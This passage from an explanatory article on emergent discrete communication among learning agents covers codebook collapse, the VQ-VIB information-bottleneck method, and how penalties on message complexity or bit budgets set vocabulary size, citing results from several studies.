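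*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that also gave symbols learned positions, but the sender picked a symbol first and then looked up its position. In one task, a listener had to reach one of nine landmarks after receiving a message of three numbers. The agents scored −96 with one-hot messages, which allow only three symbols at that length, and −60 with nine learned symbols. When messages could contain nine numbers, the two methods did equally well.

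Under the nearest-entry rule, an entry moves only when some output lands closer to it than to any other entry. An entry at (5, 5) will never be chosen if all the outputs lie near (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it never moves closer to them. Training can therefore leave most of a codebook unused, a problem called codebook collapse. If a 16-entry codebook has only two entries in use, its messages carry at most one bit instead of four.

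Agents may leave codebook entries unused because the codebook has collapsed or because they need fewer symbols. It is collapse if they would do better using more entries. Guo et al. (2022), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages Is a Trade-Off Between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, found a related problem in other emergent codes, which had fewer distinct messages than inputs, and reduced it by changing the training objective.

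Farooq and Iqbal, who trained the four search robots with a 16-entry codebook, use a moving average that shifts each entry about 1% of the way towards the average of its assigned outputs at each update. As they write the rule, an unused entry shrinks by 1% towards zero, which could bring it close enough to the outputs to be used again. They report that less than 5% of the entries were unused throughout training. One entry is 6.25% of the codebook, so all 16 must have been in use.

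### A price on every bit

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, combined vector quantisation with a price on information. Their method, VQ-VIB (vector-quantized variational information bottleneck), trains the agents to maximise

λ_U × E[U(x, y)] − λ_I × E[D(m_x ‖ m̂_c)] − λ_C × I(x; c),

where x is what the speaker sees, c is the symbol it sends and y is the listener's act. E stands for an average, and the three λ weights set the balance.

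- Utility, U, is the reward for the task.
- D measures how far the listener's idea of the input, m̂_c, is from the speaker's, m_x. The smaller it is, the more informative the code.
- I is the mutual information between inputs and symbols, in bits. Tucker and colleagues call this the code's complexity.

Utility and informativeness can differ. If the listener must choose between a red chip and a blue one, "reddish" is enough for full utility, but the informativeness term also rewards the speaker for conveying the exact shade. In practice, an extra network reconstructs the input from the symbol, and its squared error is used in place of D.

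VQ-VIB also adds randomness to the encoder. For each input, the encoder produces a mean and a spread, draws a random point from that distribution, and sends the codebook entry nearest to the point. The complexity penalty applies to any distribution that differs from a standard one centred on zero. As the weight on this penalty rises, the distributions for different inputs move closer together and overlap, so more of their points map to the same entries. Distinctions disappear if they don't increase the reward enough to offset the penalty.

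Tucker and colleagues trained agents in a two-dimensional world where a speaker sees a target and sends one symbol, and a listener has to go to the target. When they raised the penalty on complexity, the speaker used fewer entries from its fixed-size codebook, and the listener ended up in fewer different places. Raising the weight on informativeness, with no complexity penalty, made teams learn faster and reach higher rewards with every type of channel tested. This may be because the reconstruction error gives the speaker useful feedback even while the listener is still moving badly.

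The most relevant comparison for vocabulary size is in the appendix, *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, where Tucker and colleagues gave VQ-VIB agents either 9 or 100 codebook entries and gradually raised the penalty on complexity. At the same complexity, agents with 100 entries consistently earned higher rewards. This was true even below 3.17 bits, the most that nine symbols can carry, so the advantage can't come from extra capacity. Tucker and colleagues had predicted that agents would do better starting with many symbols and giving some up than starting with few. The spare symbols probably helped early in learning, as they did for Mordatch and Abbeel's agents and for urn learners.

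In a second game, the speaker named one of 330 colours using a vocabulary of 330 symbols. Even with no penalty for complexity, the agents' codes used far fewer than the 8.4 bits needed to give each colour its own symbol. Agents with one-hot symbols used about 2.3 bits without the informativeness term and 3.0 with it. Raising the vocabulary to 1,024 symbols hardly changed the results.

As the penalty on complexity rose, the agents' colour categories merged, and at different stages they resembled the colour words of different human languages. Tucker and colleagues compared the categories with those of 110 languages, using a measure on which a lower score means a closer match. The average score was 0.16 for agents trained with all three terms and 0.42 for agents rewarded only for the task. A shorter paper, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker,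 Shah and colleagues, 2022), reports that penalizing complexity led to human-like vocabulary sizes while utility stayed high.

### Three thousand symbols for photographs

In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) applied VQ-VIB to everyday photographs. The speaker and listener saw two objects from the same picture, and the listener had to identify the target. The codebook had 3,000 entries, while English speakers had used about 400 different common names for the same objects.

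The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights. The table shows the three extremes and the combination that best matched English. The last column shows the mismatch between the agents' categories and the English ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match).

| Weight on utility | On informativeness | On complexity | Difference from English vocabulary size | Success | Mismatch |
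|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 559 words | 95% | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,687 words | 83% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 381 words | 58% | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 22 words | 72% | 0.55 |

The agents used essentially one symbol for everything when all the weight was on complexity, and more than 1,500 symbols when all the weight was on informativeness. Even a complexity weight of around 0.02 reduced the vocabulary sharply.

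Gualdoni and colleagues chose the last row because it matched the English categories best, so the similarity between its vocabulary size and that of English isn't an independent prediction. The agents in that row succeeded 72% of the time, whereas agents with no complexity penalty and a small weight on utility exceeded 90%. A designer who cares only about the task would choose different weights from one who wants people to understand the code.

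Informativeness may matter more when the task changes. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, a follow-up to the VQ-VIB work, found that agents with a stronger incentive to be informative did better on harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

### What a larger codebook does

In *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the codebook without penalizing complexity. Ten agents learned separately to compress and reconstruct pictures, each training mostly on pictures from a different class, such as one handwritten digit. The researchers then paired one agent's encoder with another agent's decoder and measured the error in the reconstructed picture.

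The error tended to fall as the codebook grew. For handwritten digits it fluctuated at larger sizes, which Chen and colleagues think is because the codebook was large for such a small dataset. They conclude that larger codebooks make communication more efficient. In this task, as in the game of reproducing a number, every additional distinction can reduce the error a little.

Splitting the encoder's output into several parts and choosing an entry for each from the same codebook also reduced the error. With a codebook of 512 entries, one symbol carries at most 9 bits and 32 symbols carry up to 288 bits, while doubling the codebook adds only one bit per symbol. Splitting also reduced codebook collapse. The agents used the entries more evenly, and with eight or more symbols per message they used the codebook effectively throughout training.

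On three sets of pictures, messages of 32 symbols gave errors 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% lower than continuous messages from a simple compression network. But continuous messages did better than discrete ones when Chen and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness much as VQ-VIB does. The decoder also received the chosen entry's numbers directly from the other agent's codebook, so the agents didn't have to agree on what arbitrary symbols meant.

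In Farooq and Iqbal's search task, by contrast, a small codebook of 16 entries was enough, keeping about 88% of the information in the encoder's output. The table compares these robots with teams that communicated in other ways.

| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Codebook messages at random times | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Messages on a fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
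| Compressed continuous messages | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Messages weighted by attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Full observations shared | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| 16-symbol codebook with a learned gate | 38.8% | 800 |

The team that shared everything did slightly worse than the team with 16 symbols, and enlarging its network to match the codebook team's raised its success rate only to 36.1%. The random-timing team used the same kind of codebook as the codebook team but succeeded far less often. Much of the codebook team's advantage therefore came from learning when to send a message.

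### A weight in place of a number

With these methods, the exact vocabulary size matters less, provided it is large enough, and the agents settle how many of the available symbols to use. However, a designer who adds a penalty for complexity has to choose its weight. A simple case shows that this weight and the vocabulary size are closely related.

Return to the game in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the receiver's loss is the squared error. If the sender divides the range into V equal regions, the average loss is 1/(12V²) and each message carries log2 V bits. With a price of λ per bit, the total cost is

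1/(12V²) + λ log2 V,

which is lowest when V is about 0.34/√λ.

| Price per bit | Best number of symbols |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 34 |

Setting the penalty therefore sets the vocabulary size indirectly. (Codes with blurred borders could do slightly better, so these numbers are only a guide.) An advantage of using a penalty is that the number of symbols adapts to the task. If the states ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, mistakes would reduce the reward a hundred times as much, and a penalty of 0.01 would lead to 34 symbols instead of 3. A designer who had fixed the vocabulary at three would have to notice the change and choose again. But multiplying all the rewards by 100 also changes the number of symbols, even though the task is the same.

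The right penalty for complex codes also depends on the agents' design. When Tucker and colleagues raised the penalty's weight by 0.000008 per episode, VQ-VIB agents learned steadily simpler codes, but communication collapsed in teams with one-hot symbols, for which the weight had to rise half as fast. In the colour game, the weight had to rise ten times faster for one-hot agents than for VQ-VIB agents to cover a similar range of complexity. One-hot agents also often failed to develop a useful code unless training started with a small penalty.

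Penalizing messages can also add settings instead of replacing one. Farooq and Iqbal still chose the codebook size by hand, and they added two penalties for sending messages, one in the reward and one in the training objective. With neither penalty, the robots sent 2,891 bits per episode and succeeded 35.2% of the time. Using both cut traffic by more than two thirds and slightly raised success, and using either alone gave results in between.

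They also tried setting a budget and letting the price adjust itself. After each update,

new price = max(0, old price + 0.001 × (average bits sent − budget)),

so the price rises while the robots exceed the budget and falls while they are under it. The robots went over budget by less than 2% on average, compared with 8% under a fixed penalty, and succeeded 37.9% of the time. This version needed more careful tuning, but a budget in bits is easier to choose than an abstract weight, since a radio link may already impose one. Farooq and Iqbal's budget covers total traffic with a fixed codebook, so it controls how often the robots send symbols and leaves the number of different symbols to the designer.
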